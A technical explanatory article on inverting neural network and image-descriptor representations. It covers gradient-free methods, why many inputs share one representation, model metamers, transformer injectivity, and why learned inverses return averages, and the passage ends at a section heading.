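# Visualising neural representations without gradient descent: evolutionary search, learned inverses, and why an inverse is not unique

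## What it means to invert a neural representation

A neural network that classifies photographs converts each photograph, in stages, into lists of numbers. Only the last list is easy to interpret, because it gives one score per class. Inverting an earlier list means looking for an image from which the network would compute the same numbers. Researchers do this to find out how much information about the photograph the list retains. If every natural-looking image that matches the list shows a bird in the upper left corner, the list records the bird and its position. The network has discarded colour by that stage if the matching images come in all colours. Researchers can also invert image descriptors, the hand-written formulas engineers used to summarise images before neural networks took over most of that work.

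The usual method is gradient descent, which starts from a noise image and changes its pixels in small steps to bring its representation closer to the target. This requires derivatives of the network, which some systems don't provide. Methods that don't need them include dictionaries that pair image fragments with feature fragments, networks trained to map representations back to images, samplers, and evolutionary algorithms that vary candidate images and keep the ones that score well.

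### Layers, activations and representations

Each layer of a network takes in the numbers from the layer before it, forms weighted sums of them, and applies a simple function to each sum, most often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative values with zero. A unit, or neuron, is the part of a layer that produces one of these numbers, and the number it produces for a particular input is its activation. A layer's activations, listed in a fixed order, are its representation of the input, also called a feature vector. A network with eight layers yields eight representations of the same photograph, and inverting each one is a separate problem.

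The weights in those sums come from training. An algorithm compares the network's output with the correct answer, uses backpropagation (a pass backwards through the layers) to work out how the error depends on each weight, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. Gradient-based inversion also uses backpropagation and small adjustments, but it changes the image instead of the weights.

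Networks for images are mostly convolutional. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across its input and records how strongly the filter responds at each position. The resulting grid is called a feature map. Pooling then shrinks the map, usually by keeping the largest value in each small window. In a fully connected layer, every unit draws on all the numbers in the previous layer, so the output is no longer arranged as a grid. *How Convolutional Neural Networks See the World* (Qin, Yu and colleagues, 2018) describes the typical progression from edges and blobs of colour in the first layer, to general shapes and parts of objects in later layers, to a classification at the end.

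AlexNet, which Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton described in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, is the most important network for the early inversion experiments. They trained it on 1.2 million labelled ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. A variant won the 2012 ImageNet contest with a top-5 error (the share of photographs whose correct label was not among the five best guesses) of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. AlexNet has five convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, label these CONV1 to CONV5 and FC6 to FC8, and define a layer's output as the result of its last processing step, including pooling and normalisation. FC8 holds the raw class scores, before the softmax function turns them into probabilities.

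The table below follows that convention. The sizes are from Dosovitskiy and Brox. The last column, from Mahendran and Vedaldi's *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (2014), gives the width of the square of input pixels that can affect a single activation. Both papers use a near-copy of AlexNet that comes with the Caffe software package and takes images 227 pixels wide.

| Stage | Shape of the output | How many numbers | Input width behind each number |
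|---|---|---|---|
| Input image | 227 × 227 × 3 | 154,587 | – |
| CONV1 | 27 × 27 × 96 | 69,984 | 19 pixels |
| CONV2 | 13 × 13 × 256 | 43,264 | 67 pixels |
| CONV3 | 13 × 13 × 384 | 64,896 | 99 pixels |
| CONV4 | 13 × 13 × 384 | 64,896 | 131 pixels |
| CONV5 | 6 × 6 × 256 | 9,216 | 195 pixels |
| FC6 | 4,096 | 4,096 | whole image |
| FC7 | 4,096 | 4,096 | whole image |
| FC8 | 1,000 | 1,000 | whole image |

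Up to CONV5, a number's place in the grid still corresponds roughly to where in the picture it came from. From FC6 onwards there is no grid, so any information about position has to be encoded in the values themselves.

### Three hand-designed descriptors

Three older descriptors often serve as test cases. Two of them rely on image gradients, which are changes in brightness from one pixel to the next and are unrelated to gradient descent.

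HOG, short for histograms of oriented gradients, divides an image into small cells and measures how strong the edges in each cell are in each direction. It then normalises these measurements against those of neighbouring cells. Dalal and Triggs introduced it in *Histograms of Oriented Gradients for Human Detection* (2005) to find people in photographs. Dosovitskiy and Brox inverted a version that describes each 8-by-8-pixel cell with 31 numbers, so an image of 256 by 256 pixels becomes a list of 31,744 numbers.

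SIFT, the scale-invariant feature transform, describes an image at selected points. *Distinctive Image Features from Scale-Invariant Keypoints* (Lowe, 2004) presents it as a method for matching different views of the same object or scene. The algorithm finds stable keypoints, gives each a scale and an orientation, and records the brightness gradients around it relative to both, so that the description holds up when the image is rotated or resized. Dense SIFT skips the keypoint search and computes the same kind of description on a regular grid.

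Local binary patterns (LBP) compares each pixel with its eight neighbours and records a 1 for each brighter neighbour and a 0 for each of the others. The version in Dosovitskiy and Brox merges the 256 possible patterns into 58 and counts how often each occurs in each cell of 16 by 16 pixels.

### Reproducing a representation, or driving one unit

Two different tasks are called visualisation, and they can produce similar pictures. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, wrote both in the same notation, which makes the difference easy to see. Let Φ(x) be the representation that the system computes from an image x.

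In inversion there is a target representation Φ₀, normally computed from a real photograph, and the task is to make the distance between Φ(x) and Φ₀ as small as possible:

‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² / ‖Φ₀‖²

When this reaches zero, x produces exactly the representation Φ₀ and is called a pre-image of Φ₀. x need not be the original photograph, because many inputs can share one representation.

Activation maximization looks for an image that makes a single chosen unit, such as the "tree frog" unit in FC8, as active as possible, without using a photograph as the target. The formula replaces the distance with the inner product of Φ(x) and a vector that has a 1 for the chosen unit and 0 everywhere else. Unlike a distance, an activation has no natural stopping point. Mahendran and Vedaldi point out that in a network without normalisation layers, stretching the image's brightness range raises the activations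 by the same factor, so the method has to limit the pixel values to keep the search from simply increasing the contrast. For output units, Qin and colleagues advise maximizing the raw class score rather than the softmax probability, because an image can raise the probability of one class merely by lowering the scores of the others.

An inversion is evidence about what a whole layer kept of one particular photograph, whereas a maximizing image is evidence about what excites one unit and may resemble nothing the network would ever be given. Mahendran and Vedaldi cite a case in which Nguyen and colleagues used genetic programming, a kind of evolutionary search that edits images through sequences of operations. The search produced images that a modern network assigned to any class the researchers chose, although they looked like members of no class. This was activation maximization, but the same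 search would perform inversion if its fitness, the score that decides which candidates survive, measured closeness to a target representation.

The DeconvNet of Zeiler and Fergus also turns activations back into pictures, but it does not perform inversion in Mahendran and Vedaldi's sense, which allows only the representation (the final list of numbers) and general assumptions about images. DeconvNet sends activations backwards through a transposed copy of the network and also uses a record of where the largest value sat in each pooling window. That record comes from the original image and is not part of the representation, so a sharp DeconvNet picture is weak evidence that the representation alone contains enough information to produce it.

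### Inversion by gradient descent

Mahendran and Vedaldi's method is the standard with which the others are compared. It starts from random noise and minimises the relative distance given above plus two weighted penalties: ‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² / ‖Φ₀‖² + λ₁R₁(x) + λ₂R₂(x). The first term is the loss, which ties the picture to the representation. The penalties, which the two researchers designed by hand, are the image prior, a stand-in for the requirement that the result look like a photograph. R₁ sums the sixth powers of the pixel values, after subtracting the mean, and so discourages extreme values. R₂, a form of total variation, sums differences between neighbouring pixels and so favours smooth patches over speckle. At each of a few hundred steps, the algorithm uses backpropagation to find the derivative of the loss with respect to every pixel, adds the derivatives of the penalties, and adjusts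 the whole image slightly to reduce the total. The images look like photographs largely because of the prior; when Mahendran and Vedaldi weakened it considerably, the images still matched their targets closely but barely resembled photographs. The prior also introduces artefacts. Plain total variation produced isolated spikes when they inverted one of the early layers, and the squared form removed the spikes but blurred the edges.

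### When there are no derivatives

This algorithm requires only that a system have computable derivatives. The standard software for HOG and dense SIFT computes the descriptors but not their derivatives, so Mahendran and Vedaldi rebuilt both descriptors as convolutional networks and backpropagated through them. The networks' outputs were numerically indistinguishable from those of the reference software. Vondrick and colleagues had earlier tried to optimise a similar objective for HOG directly and did no better than with their own dictionary method. Mahendran and Vedaldi got a better result, which they attribute to their choice of image prior and to having the derivative. Giving up derivatives where they are available therefore seems to worsen results, and the case for derivative-free methods is strongest where derivatives are unavailable.

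LBP is the clearest example. Each bit records only whether one pixel is brighter than another. Brightening a pixel slightly nearly always leaves the bit unchanged, but occasionally flips it. The derivative is zero in the first case and undefined in the second, so an algorithm can't use it to decide how to change the image. Dosovitskiy and Brox chose LBP partly for this reason.

Other systems may be smooth enough to differentiate, but outsiders can't see how they compute their outputs. For example, a classifier behind a web service accepts an image and returns scores, while its owner keeps the weights private. One could estimate the gradient by changing each pixel value slightly and measuring how the scores change, but an image of AlexNet's input size has 154,587 pixel values, so a single step of gradient descent would take at least that many queries. Gradients are even harder to get from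 brain recordings, which Dosovitskiy and Brox also mention. An experimenter can show a picture and record the response, but has no formula to differentiate, and noise would hide the effect of changing one pixel.

### What "without gradient descent" means

"Without gradient descent" means that these methods do not differentiate the studied system's output with respect to the image or use that derivative to change the image. Training can still use gradients. Gradient descent trained AlexNet, and it also trains a learned inverse, a model that predicts the input from the representation.

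Dosovitskiy and Brox trained a network to turn AlexNet's representations back into images. They ran each training photograph through AlexNet, gave the resulting representation to the new network, and compared the image it produced with the original, pixel by pixel. They then backpropagated the error through the new network only and adjusted its weights. AlexNet only supplied the representations, so any function that produces numbers from images could have replaced it. Once trained, the new network inverts a representation in a single forward pass, which requires no derivatives and is much faster than several hundred steps of gradient descent.

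The argument above holds because the training loss compares images. Training the inverse to reduce its re-encoding error, which is the distance between the target and the representation computed from the reconstruction, would require backpropagation through the system under study, though not when the trained inverse is used. A search can also use an image generator, a network with learned weights that turns a short input vector into a realistic picture. If an evolutionary algorithm searches over these vectors using only the system's responses, the search counts as gradient-free, even though the generator was trained with gradients. Adjusting the vector by backpropagation through the generator and the system is gradient descent on the input in fewer coordinates.

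Methods that don't use derivatives need something else instead. *Visualizing Object Detection Features* (2015) compared four algorithms, and paired dictionary learning gave the best pictures of HOG. Both paired dictionary learning and learned inverses need example images paired with their features. Evolutionary search needs no examples, but it has to query the system many times.

| Method | What it needs | What it returns |
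|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent on the image (for comparison) | Derivatives of the system; a hand-made image prior | One image per run, and a different one from a different start |
| Paired dictionary | Image–feature pairs | One image |
| Learned inverse with squared error | Image–feature pairs in large numbers | An average, the expected pre-image |
| Learned inverse aimed at one valid input | Image–feature pairs and a training loss that does not reward averages | One image |
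| Sampler | Image–feature pairs, or a pretrained generator and repeated queries | Many samples |
| Evolutionary search | Repeated queries; in some versions a pretrained generator as well | One image per run, or a population of candidates |

Pairs and queries both come from running the system on images, but in practice they differ in when the system is needed. Researchers can collect pairs once, in advance, and then no longer need the system, which suits brain recordings from a finished experiment. Queries depend on what the search has found so far, so the system, along with any willing subjects or paid-for calls it requires, must remain available until the search ends.

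## Why many inputs share one representation

The pre-image of a representation Φ₀ is the set of all inputs x for which Φ(x) = Φ₀. If Φ is injective, each such set has at most one member, and an exact inversion can only return the original input. Most image networks and descriptors are not injective, so an inversion method returns one of many possible inputs. The shape of the pre-image determines how much the reconstructed image can vary.

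Each stage of a network has its own pre-image set for a given photograph. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) define one for every layer, one for the raw class scores (the logits) and one for the predicted class. Where each layer draws only on the layer before it, these sets can grow with depth but never shrink, because two photographs with the same CONV3 output must also have the same FC6 output.

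### Where inputs merge

When a layer computes fewer weighted sums than it has input values, some different inputs produce the same sums. For example, x₁ + x₂ equals 2 at both (1, 1) and (0, 2). These points differ by (−1, 1), and adding any multiple of (−1, 1) to an input leaves the sum unchanged. Directions with this property form the null space of the weights. With n input values and m sums, the null space has at least n − m dimensions. For a linear map from AlexNet's 154,587 input values to its 1,000 FC8 outputs, that is at least 153,587 dimensions. AlexNet is not linear, but wherever it has derivatives, the same minimum applies to very small changes to an image.

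The other operations also give different inputs the same output. A ReLU outputs 0 for every sum that is not positive. Max pooling returns 5 for both the window (5, 1, 0, 2) and the window (3, 4, 5, 5), discarding the position of the largest value and all the smaller values. Layer normalisation, a standard part of language models, subtracts the mean of a list from each value and divides by the list's spread, so (1, 2, 3) and (11, 12, 13) come out the same. HOG's normalisation similarly removes most of the effect of contrast.

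A histogram doesn't record where patterns occur, so two LBP cells that contain the same brightness patterns in different arrangements have the same description. Because LBP only compares neighbouring pixels, brightening a whole photograph by a constant amount also leaves its description unchanged, provided no pixel reaches the maximum value.

These invariances follow from the network's design and exist before any training. Training adds others, because it can adjust the weights until the differences between two photographs of the same class cancel out or end up on the zero side of a ReLU. Some of this is desirable, since a bird should count as a bird wherever it is in the frame. But Jacobsen and colleagues argue that cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, does not push a network to use everything that distinguishes the classes. A few highly predictive features can be enough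 to make the loss small.

### A worked example

A layer with two inputs and two units, h = ReLU(x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂), gives the output h = (2, 0) for infinitely many inputs. Since h₁ is positive, the ReLU left its sum unchanged, so x₁ + x₂ = 2. The zero in h₂ requires only that x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0. The inputs that meet both conditions form a ray that starts at (1, 1) and passes through (0, 2) and (−1, 3). The ReLU is the only reason there is more than one, because without it the layer would be injective and only (1, 1) would map to (2, 0).

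The ray is convex, meaning that the line segment between any two of its points stays inside it. The pre-image set of any single ReLU layer's output is also convex. Each positive output number gives a linear equation that the input must satisfy, and each zero gives a linear inequality. If two inputs satisfy all of these, so does every weighted average of them.

Suppose another unit takes the maximum of h₁ and h₂ and outputs 2. Either h₁ = 2 and h₂ is no larger, or h₂ = 2 and h₁ is no larger. The inputs that satisfy these conditions form two rays that meet at (2, 0), one through (0, 2) and the other through (0, −2). This V-shaped set is not convex, because (0, 2) and (0, −2) both produce 2 but the point halfway between them, (0, 0), produces 0. A learned inverse that returns the average of several correct inputs can therefore return an incorrect one.

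Larger ReLU networks have the same kind of geometry. Each input makes some units positive and leaves the others at zero. Across all inputs with the same on–off pattern, each unit computes a fixed weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The pattern therefore defines a set of linear inequalities on the input, and requiring the output to equal Φ₀ adds linear equations. The inputs that satisfy all of these constraints form a polyhedron, a region with flat sides that may extend to infinity. The pre-image set is the union of these polyhedra, one for each pattern that can produce Φ₀. The same is true of networks with max pooling, because max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a).

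A network with N units has up to 2ᴺ patterns. Many contribute nothing, but 50 units already give about 10¹⁵ to consider, so listing the polyhedra is feasible only for very small networks.

Some pre-image sets consist of isolated points instead. *Inverting Non-Injective Functions with Twin Neural Network Regression* (Wetzel, 2026) uses the function x³ − x, which is zero at −1, 0 and 1. The function is locally injective around each of these points, so anyone who knows roughly where the input lies can recover it exactly. Knowing this isn't enough for the ReLU layer, because every neighbourhood of (0, 2) contains other points of the ray.

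### Finding members of the set by algebra

The polyhedra above are described by linear equations and inequalities, so linear programming can find points in them that minimise or maximise a weighted sum of the variables. Suppose that both inputs in the example must lie between −3 and 3. Minimising x₁ over the ray then gives (−1, 3), and maximising it gives (1, 1). The V needs one linear program per arm. This kind of inversion takes no gradient steps, but it requires the network's weights, so it doesn't help with a classifier that outsiders can only query.

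Lu, Kita and Nishikawa (1999), in *Inverting Feedforward Neural Networks Using Linear and Nonlinear Programming*, studied networks whose units apply a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped function, instead of ReLU. They treated inversion as a search for an input that lies within a permitted range, produces the target output and, among all such inputs, best meets a criterion the user chooses, such as minimising or maximising one input value or being close to a reference point. They point out that gradient descent on the output error doesn't give the user this control, because the solution it reaches depends mainly on where it starts.

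They replaced each sigmoid with straight segments between 14 grid points so that linear-programming algorithms could handle the problem. This approximation introduces some error. In a small network trained on the exclusive-or problem, one solution for a target of 0.9 produced an output of about 0.909. A finer grid reduces such errors. The algorithm also does not guarantee the best overall solution, because the problem is not convex. But once it has found an input, the sums arriving at the first hidden layer are known. Any other input that produces the same sums is also a pre-image, and ordinary linear programming can find more of these without further approximation.

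Lu and colleagues used the method to test how far a pre-image set extends beyond the data. They trained a network with three hidden units on four measurements from each of 60 iris flowers. On 90 other flowers, it correctly classified 100% of one species (setosa), 93.3% of the second and 96.7% of the third. For each of 30 setosa test flowers, they then computed inputs that give the same output while making each measurement in turn as small and as large as possible. All 240 resulting inputs had at least one measurement near zero, which no real iris has, and the network classified all 240 as setosa. Because these inputs were chosen to be extreme, they are evidence of how far the set extends, not of what a typical member looks like. The network's accuracy on the test flowers had not revealed that it would classify such unrealistic inputs as setosa.

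When many inputs to a layer of plain weighted sums produce the same output, the pseudo-inverse of the weight matrix gives the shortest one, which is also the only one without a null-space component. For x₁ + x₂ = 2 it gives (1, 1), and every other solution is (1, 1) plus a multiple of (1, −1). Rossen (1990), in *Closed-Form Inversion of Backpropagation Networks*, extended this to a network with one hidden layer. The method works backwards from the output, undoing each sigmoid with its inverse function and each set of weights with its pseudo-inverse.

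Rossen computed the pseudo-inverse by singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into independent directions and gives the factor, or singular value, by which it stretches each one. The same calculation lists null-space directions of the first layer's weights, which the weights map to zero. Adding any combination of these directions to Rossen's solution gives another pre-image, so a user can make an implausible solution more plausible without changing the output. Such an inverse does not always exist, because the inverse sigmoid is defined only for values between −1 and 1. Rossen's condition for a true inverse is that the network narrows towards its output, both in the number of units and in the rank of its weights. The method doesn't transfer directly to ReLU networks, because a zero could have come from any sum that was not positive.

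The pseudo-inverse sets the null-space component of the reconstructed picture to zero, although the original photograph almost certainly had a nonzero one. Any detail lost this way is missing because of a convention, and another pre-image with plenty of detail would match the representation equally well.

### Inputs with nearly equal representations

Even an injective mapping can leave an input undetermined in practice. The mapping h = (x₁, 0.001x₂) gives every input a different representation, yet changing x₂ by 10 changes h by only 0.01. If a search stops once the re-encoding error falls to 0.01, or if h comes from a measurement with that much noise, the recovered x₂ can be off by as much as 10. The candidates for a visualisation therefore include every input whose representation lies within the tolerance of the target, not just the exact pre-images.

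Singular values measure this effect. The one for x₂ is 0.001, so recovering x₂ multiplies any error in h by 1,000. A null-space direction is the extreme case, with a singular value of zero. Rossen found a related instability when the singular values of the output weights differ by much more than a factor of ten. A small random change to the target then often produces one that his method cannot invert at all.

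### How large the invariances of trained networks are

Jacobsen and colleagues found a way to see members of a pre-image set without searching. They built an image classifier, the fully invertible RevNet, from layers that are each exactly invertible, so the final output has as many numbers as the input. For ImageNet, 1,000 of these numbers are the class scores, and the classifier ignores the rest. Because the layers are injective, different images come to share a representation only when the classifier drops the unused numbers.

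Combining the class scores from one photograph with the unused numbers from another, then running the invertible network backwards, produced an image that had exactly the first photograph's scores but looked like the second. This method could pair almost any content with any set of 1,000 scores. The network's accuracy was ordinary for the time. Its top-1 error (the share of images for which its best guess was wrong) was 29.5% on ImageNet, against 28.7% for the widely used VGG19 and 24.7% for ResNet-50. The problem also appeared in a conventional ResNet-152, where using gradient descent to match the scores produced the same kind of images with approximately equal scores.

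A synthetic task allowed more control. A network learned to tell, with 100% accuracy, whether a point in 100 dimensions lay on a sphere of radius 1 or of radius 10. Yet moving points from the inner sphere to the outer one could leave its prediction unchanged. A second classifier, trained on the numbers the first one didn't use, did not have this weakness in the region examined. The information needed to tell the spheres apart was therefore still present, but the original classifier didn't use it.

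These experiments concern the class scores, where one would expect the most merging of inputs. Jacobsen and colleagues illustrated their ImageNet result with examples but did not test it on human observers. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) ran such tests for many stages of many networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. In perception research, metamers are physically different stimuli that people cannot tell apart. A model metamer is an input whose activations at a chosen stage nearly equal those of a natural image or sound.

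Feather and colleagues started from white noise and used gradient descent to match the activations. They accepted the result as a metamer only if three measures of the match were far better than for random pairs of natural stimuli and the network assigned it to the same class as the original. People then sorted the images into 16 categories. The first experiment used five networks trained on ImageNet and 22 participants, and the second used five networks trained on larger datasets and 21 participants. For all ten networks, people recognised metamers from deeper stages less well and came close to chance at the last stages, while the networks classified the metamers about as well as natural images. Two speech networks gave similar results with 20 listeners, who picked the word they heard from 793 possibilities. Four networks trained without class labels also gave similar results, so labels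 are an unlikely cause.

Many late-stage metamers looked like noise. Mahendran and Vedaldi's inversions looked far more like photographs, and the image prior explains much of the difference. When Feather and colleagues added a smoothness prior for AlexNet, people recognised the metamers more often, though still much less often than natural images. The prior left the network unchanged and affected only which near pre-image the search returned. A recognisable picture from a late layer is therefore weak evidence that the layer's activations determine what the picture shows, because unrecognisable images may match the same activations.

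Research on reducing these invariances has produced mixed results. Adversarial training teaches a network to classify images correctly despite small changes chosen to make it err. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that this training made classifiers more vulnerable to small changes that alter an image's true class but not the prediction. Feather and colleagues found that it made metamers from late stages easier for people to recognise, though never fully recognisable. Both findings can be true because the two studies searched different regions. Jacobsen tested small steps away from a real image, within the range where the network had been trained to keep its prediction unchanged, while Feather and colleagues started from noise and could end anywhere in the set of inputs that share a representation. Which finding matters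 more for an inversion depends on whether it starts from a photograph or from noise.

### Language models as a counter-example

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, argue that transformers, the networks behind current language models, almost surely give any two different prompts different hidden states at the last token. A prompt is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a hidden state is the list of numbers the model computes at each token's position.

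The paper *Language models are injective and hence invertible* claims that different prompts produce different hidden states. The claim does not extend to the text a model writes, and many prompts do lead to the same answer. According to a blog post with the same title, when the claim became public, many people posted chatbot answers that seemed to refute it.

The theorem has several conditions:

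- The model is a decoder-only transformer, in which each position depends only on its own token and earlier ones. Its vocabulary and maximum prompt length are finite.
- Every component is real-analytic in the parameters, meaning that near any point a convergent power series describes it. Softmax, layer normalisation with its usual small constant, and smooth activation functions such as GELU all qualify. ReLU does not.
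- The initial parameters come from a continuous random distribution, and training consists of a finite number of gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

Nikolaou and colleagues fix two prompts and treat the squared distance between their last hidden states as a function of the model's parameters. This function is real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. They rule out the first case by describing parameter values that separate the two prompts, for instance by making the last position attend almost entirely to the first token where they differ. There are only finitely many pairs of prompts, so the parameter values that merge at least one pair also form a set with no volume, and random initialisation has probability zero of landing there. Gradient descent can stretch and bend the space of parameters, but the starting points it moves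 into that set have total probability zero.

They also looked for collisions in six models. No two of 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs, had the same last-token state. The threshold for a collision was a distance of 0.000001, and the smallest distance for Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 at the first layer and 0.620 at the last. They then took the ten prompts with the closest states and appended every token in the vocabulary to each. This gave more than 343 billion pairs per model and again no collisions. These tests cover a tiny share of the possible prompts.

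Their recovery algorithm, SIPIT, rebuilds a prompt one token at a time. It runs the model on candidates for the first token, keeps the one whose hidden state matches the observed state, and then does the same for the next token. A prompt of T tokens takes at most T times the vocabulary size in trials. On GPT-2 Small, SIPIT recovered all of 100 prompts of 20 tokens exactly, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. It uses gradients to order the candidates. Trying them in random order needs no gradients and was just as accurate, but took about 65 minutes per prompt. Both versions need the hidden state at every position of a layer. The theorem implies that the last state alone identifies the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave recovering it efficiently from that state to future work.

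Later papers mostly accept the theorem and examine its limits. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension from hidden states to output probabilities. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, also recovered every prompt in a test of SIPIT on GPT-2. Their own method searches over continuous inputs at each position and converts the result to a real token only when that search ends. On ten-token prompts from a web corpus, it recovered 35.0% exactly when it checked up to 100 candidate tokens per position, 66.9% with up to 2,000 and 97.5% with up to 10,000, although the larger settings also allowed more search steps. On Wikipedia sentences, the smallest setting recovered only 10.0%. The errors clustered on common function words, whose input vectors lie close together. In some positions the search came close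 to the target state but ended near the wrong token, so near pre-images reappear when inputs don't have to be real tokens.

*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) makes the same distinction in general terms. Transformers are invertible on inputs restricted to language but not on arbitrary inputs, where an artificial input that reproduces a model's output need not resemble the original.

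Rounding is the more serious limitation, because the theorem assumes real numbers and computers store only a fixed number of digits. Barbero, Banino and colleagues had already proved in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) that some pairs of different sequences have arbitrarily close last-token states. This is compatible with injectivity, but at low precision the two states can become identical, and the model then cannot respond to the two sequences differently. Barbero and colleagues link this effect to mistakes in counting and copying.

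Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, calculates how much error a finite set of prompts can tolerate. If the smallest distance between any two hidden states is m, errors below m/2 leave all the prompts distinguishable, while larger errors can merge two of them. In tests on Llama-3 and Qwen models, he found no collisions at the models' normal 16-bit precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, and a modest number with activations rounded to 4 bits. Nikolaou and colleagues had found none at 4 bits, but they rounded the weights instead. Rounding weights changes the function the model computes, whereas rounding activations merges nearby states directly. Von Strauss also notes that the proof does not cover ReLU or low-precision training. The blog post concludes that models with ReLU or rounding are not injective, but this does not follow from the fact that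 the theorem does not cover them.

Once prompts are long enough, some must share the same last state, because each state is stored in a finite number of bits. A state of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each can take at most 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ values. Llama-3.1-8B's vocabulary of 128,255 tokens allows about 2⁶⁷⁹⁰⁰ prompts of 4,000 tokens, so a model with a state of that size must give some of them the same last state. SIPIT uses the states at all positions, which together do not have this limit because their number grows with the prompt.

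The same count is far less favourable for images. Nikolaou and colleagues leave vision transformers as an open problem. Digital images, like prompts, are finite in number, but a colour image of AlexNet's input size takes up 1,236,696 bits at 8 bits per value, while its FC8 representation takes up 32,000 bits at 32 bits per number. So on average, at least 2¹²⁰⁴⁶⁹⁶ images share each possible FC8 output. Nearly all of these images are noise, and the count doesn't show how many look like photographs.

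## Why a learned inverse returns an average

A learned inverse outputs one image for each representation, even when thousands of photographs share or nearly share that representation. The training loss determines which image it outputs. The usual choice is squared error, the squared difference between the predicted and true value of each pixel, added up over the image. An inverse that minimises this error returns the average of the photographs that could have produced the representation. This averaging causes most of the blur in the pictures that these methods produce.

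### From squared error to the mean

Consider one pixel and one representation Φ₀. Let x be the pixel's value in a photograph drawn at random from those with representation Φ₀, and let m be the average of x over those photographs. The inverse sees only Φ₀, so it must give the same answer c for all of them. Writing x − c as (x − m) + (m − c) and squaring gives

(x − c)² = (x − m)² + 2(x − m)(m − c) + (m − c)²

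Now average both sides over the photographs. The first term on the right becomes the variance of the pixel, which does not depend on c. The middle term disappears, because m − c is a constant and x − m averages to zero. What remains is

average squared error = variance + (m − c)²

and this is smallest when c = m. For example, if the pixel is black (0) in three photographs out of four and white (1) in the fourth, then m is 0.25 and the variance is 0.1875. Answering 0, which is right three times out of four, costs 0.25. Answering 0.25, which is never right, costs only 0.1875.

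The squared error of a whole image is the sum of the errors of its pixels, so the same argument applies to each pixel separately, and the best image is the average image. Averaging over all representations as well gives a formula that Bishop (1994), in *Mixture Density Networks*, derived for neural networks in general. For an inverse f that turns a representation φ into an image, and with E standing for an average, it reads (apart from a factor of one half)

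E‖x − f(φ)‖² = E‖f(φ) − E[x | φ]‖² + E‖x − E[x | φ]‖²

E[x | φ] is the conditional mean, the average image among those with representation φ. Only the first term on the right depends on the inverse's weights, and training can in principle bring it to zero. The second term is the variance among images with the same representation, which training cannot reduce. *Locally-Supervised Global Image Restoration* (2025) states the same result for photographs with missing pixels and calls it well known.

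Dosovitskiy and Brox named the conditional mean the expected pre-image. They wanted the full distribution of images for each representation but could not compute it directly, so they used its average. Common kinds of photograph count for more in this average than rare ones. They computed HOG, SIFT and LBP from grey versions of photographs, so the descriptors contained no colour, yet the inverse often coloured grass, trees, sea and sky correctly. Grass is green in most photographs, so its average colour is green. In some pictures of people the inverse left areas grey, as one would expect from averaging over clothes of many colours. When they switched on a single unit of FC8 and set the others to zero, the inverse produced something that looked like an average of all the photographs of that class rather than a typical apple or school bus.

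Under squared error, the best output is the mean of the possible targets, whatever the rest of their distribution looks like. *Noise2Noise* (2018) points out that adding random noise to the training targets therefore does not change the best output, as long as the noise averages to zero. Given enough photographs, an inverse trained on very grainy ones would return the same smooth pictures as one trained on clean ones.

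The derivation assumes unlimited data, a network flexible enough to represent the conditional mean, and training that finds the minimum. Bishop notes that with limited data one has to restrict the network's flexibility to avoid overfitting. Even in a collection of a million photographs, hardly any two will have exactly the same 4,096 numbers in FC6, so a sufficiently flexible network could reach zero training error by memorising which photograph goes with which numbers. It would then be useless for new photographs. To work on those, a network has to produce similar outputs for similar representations, so in practice it averages over near pre-images as well as exact ones.

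### When the average is itself a pre-image

For a linear map, the average of several correct answers is also correct. Suppose Φ(x) = Wx, where W is a matrix of weights, and x₁, x₂ and x₃ all produce Φ₀. Applying W to their average gives the average of Wx₁, Wx₂ and Wx₃, which is Φ₀. D'Souza, Vijayakumar and Schaal (2001) use this proof for robot movements in *Learning Inverse Kinematics*.

The argument holds whenever the pre-image set is convex, because the average then stays in the set. This includes some nonlinear cases, such as a single ReLU layer.

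The V-shaped set from the example with a maximum unit is not convex. If its members (0, 2) and (0, −2) are equally common in the training data, the learned inverse returns (0, 0), which re-encodes to 0 instead of 2. If 80% of the training inputs with output 2 are (0, 2) and 20% are (0, −2), it returns (0, 1.2), which re-encodes to 1.2. If a share p of them is (0, 2) and the rest are (0, −2), it returns (0, 4p − 2), which re-encodes to |4p − 2|. This equals 2 only when one of the two inputs never occurs. The picture and how far it misses the target therefore depend on the training data, so two groups that invert the same layer with different photograph collections should expect different pictures.

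An average can also be correct by luck. Wetzel writes that ordinary regression has to average over incompatible solutions and that the result is often not a valid pre-image. His function from the previous section, x³ − x, has three solutions for any target between about −0.385 and 0.385, and they always add up to zero. If the three are equally common in the training data, the learned inverse returns 0 for all of these targets. This is correct only when the target is 0, so testing the inverse only there would not reveal the error.

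When the pre-image set is convex, an average of pre-images is also a pre-image, but it may not look like something a camera would record. For example, a linear descriptor might record the mean brightness of each block of 8 by 8 pixels. The average of all photographs with the same block values also has those values, so its re-encoding error is zero, but it looks like a smeared version of the blocks. This can happen because photographs do not form a convex set (the average of two of them is a double exposure).

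### Robot arms

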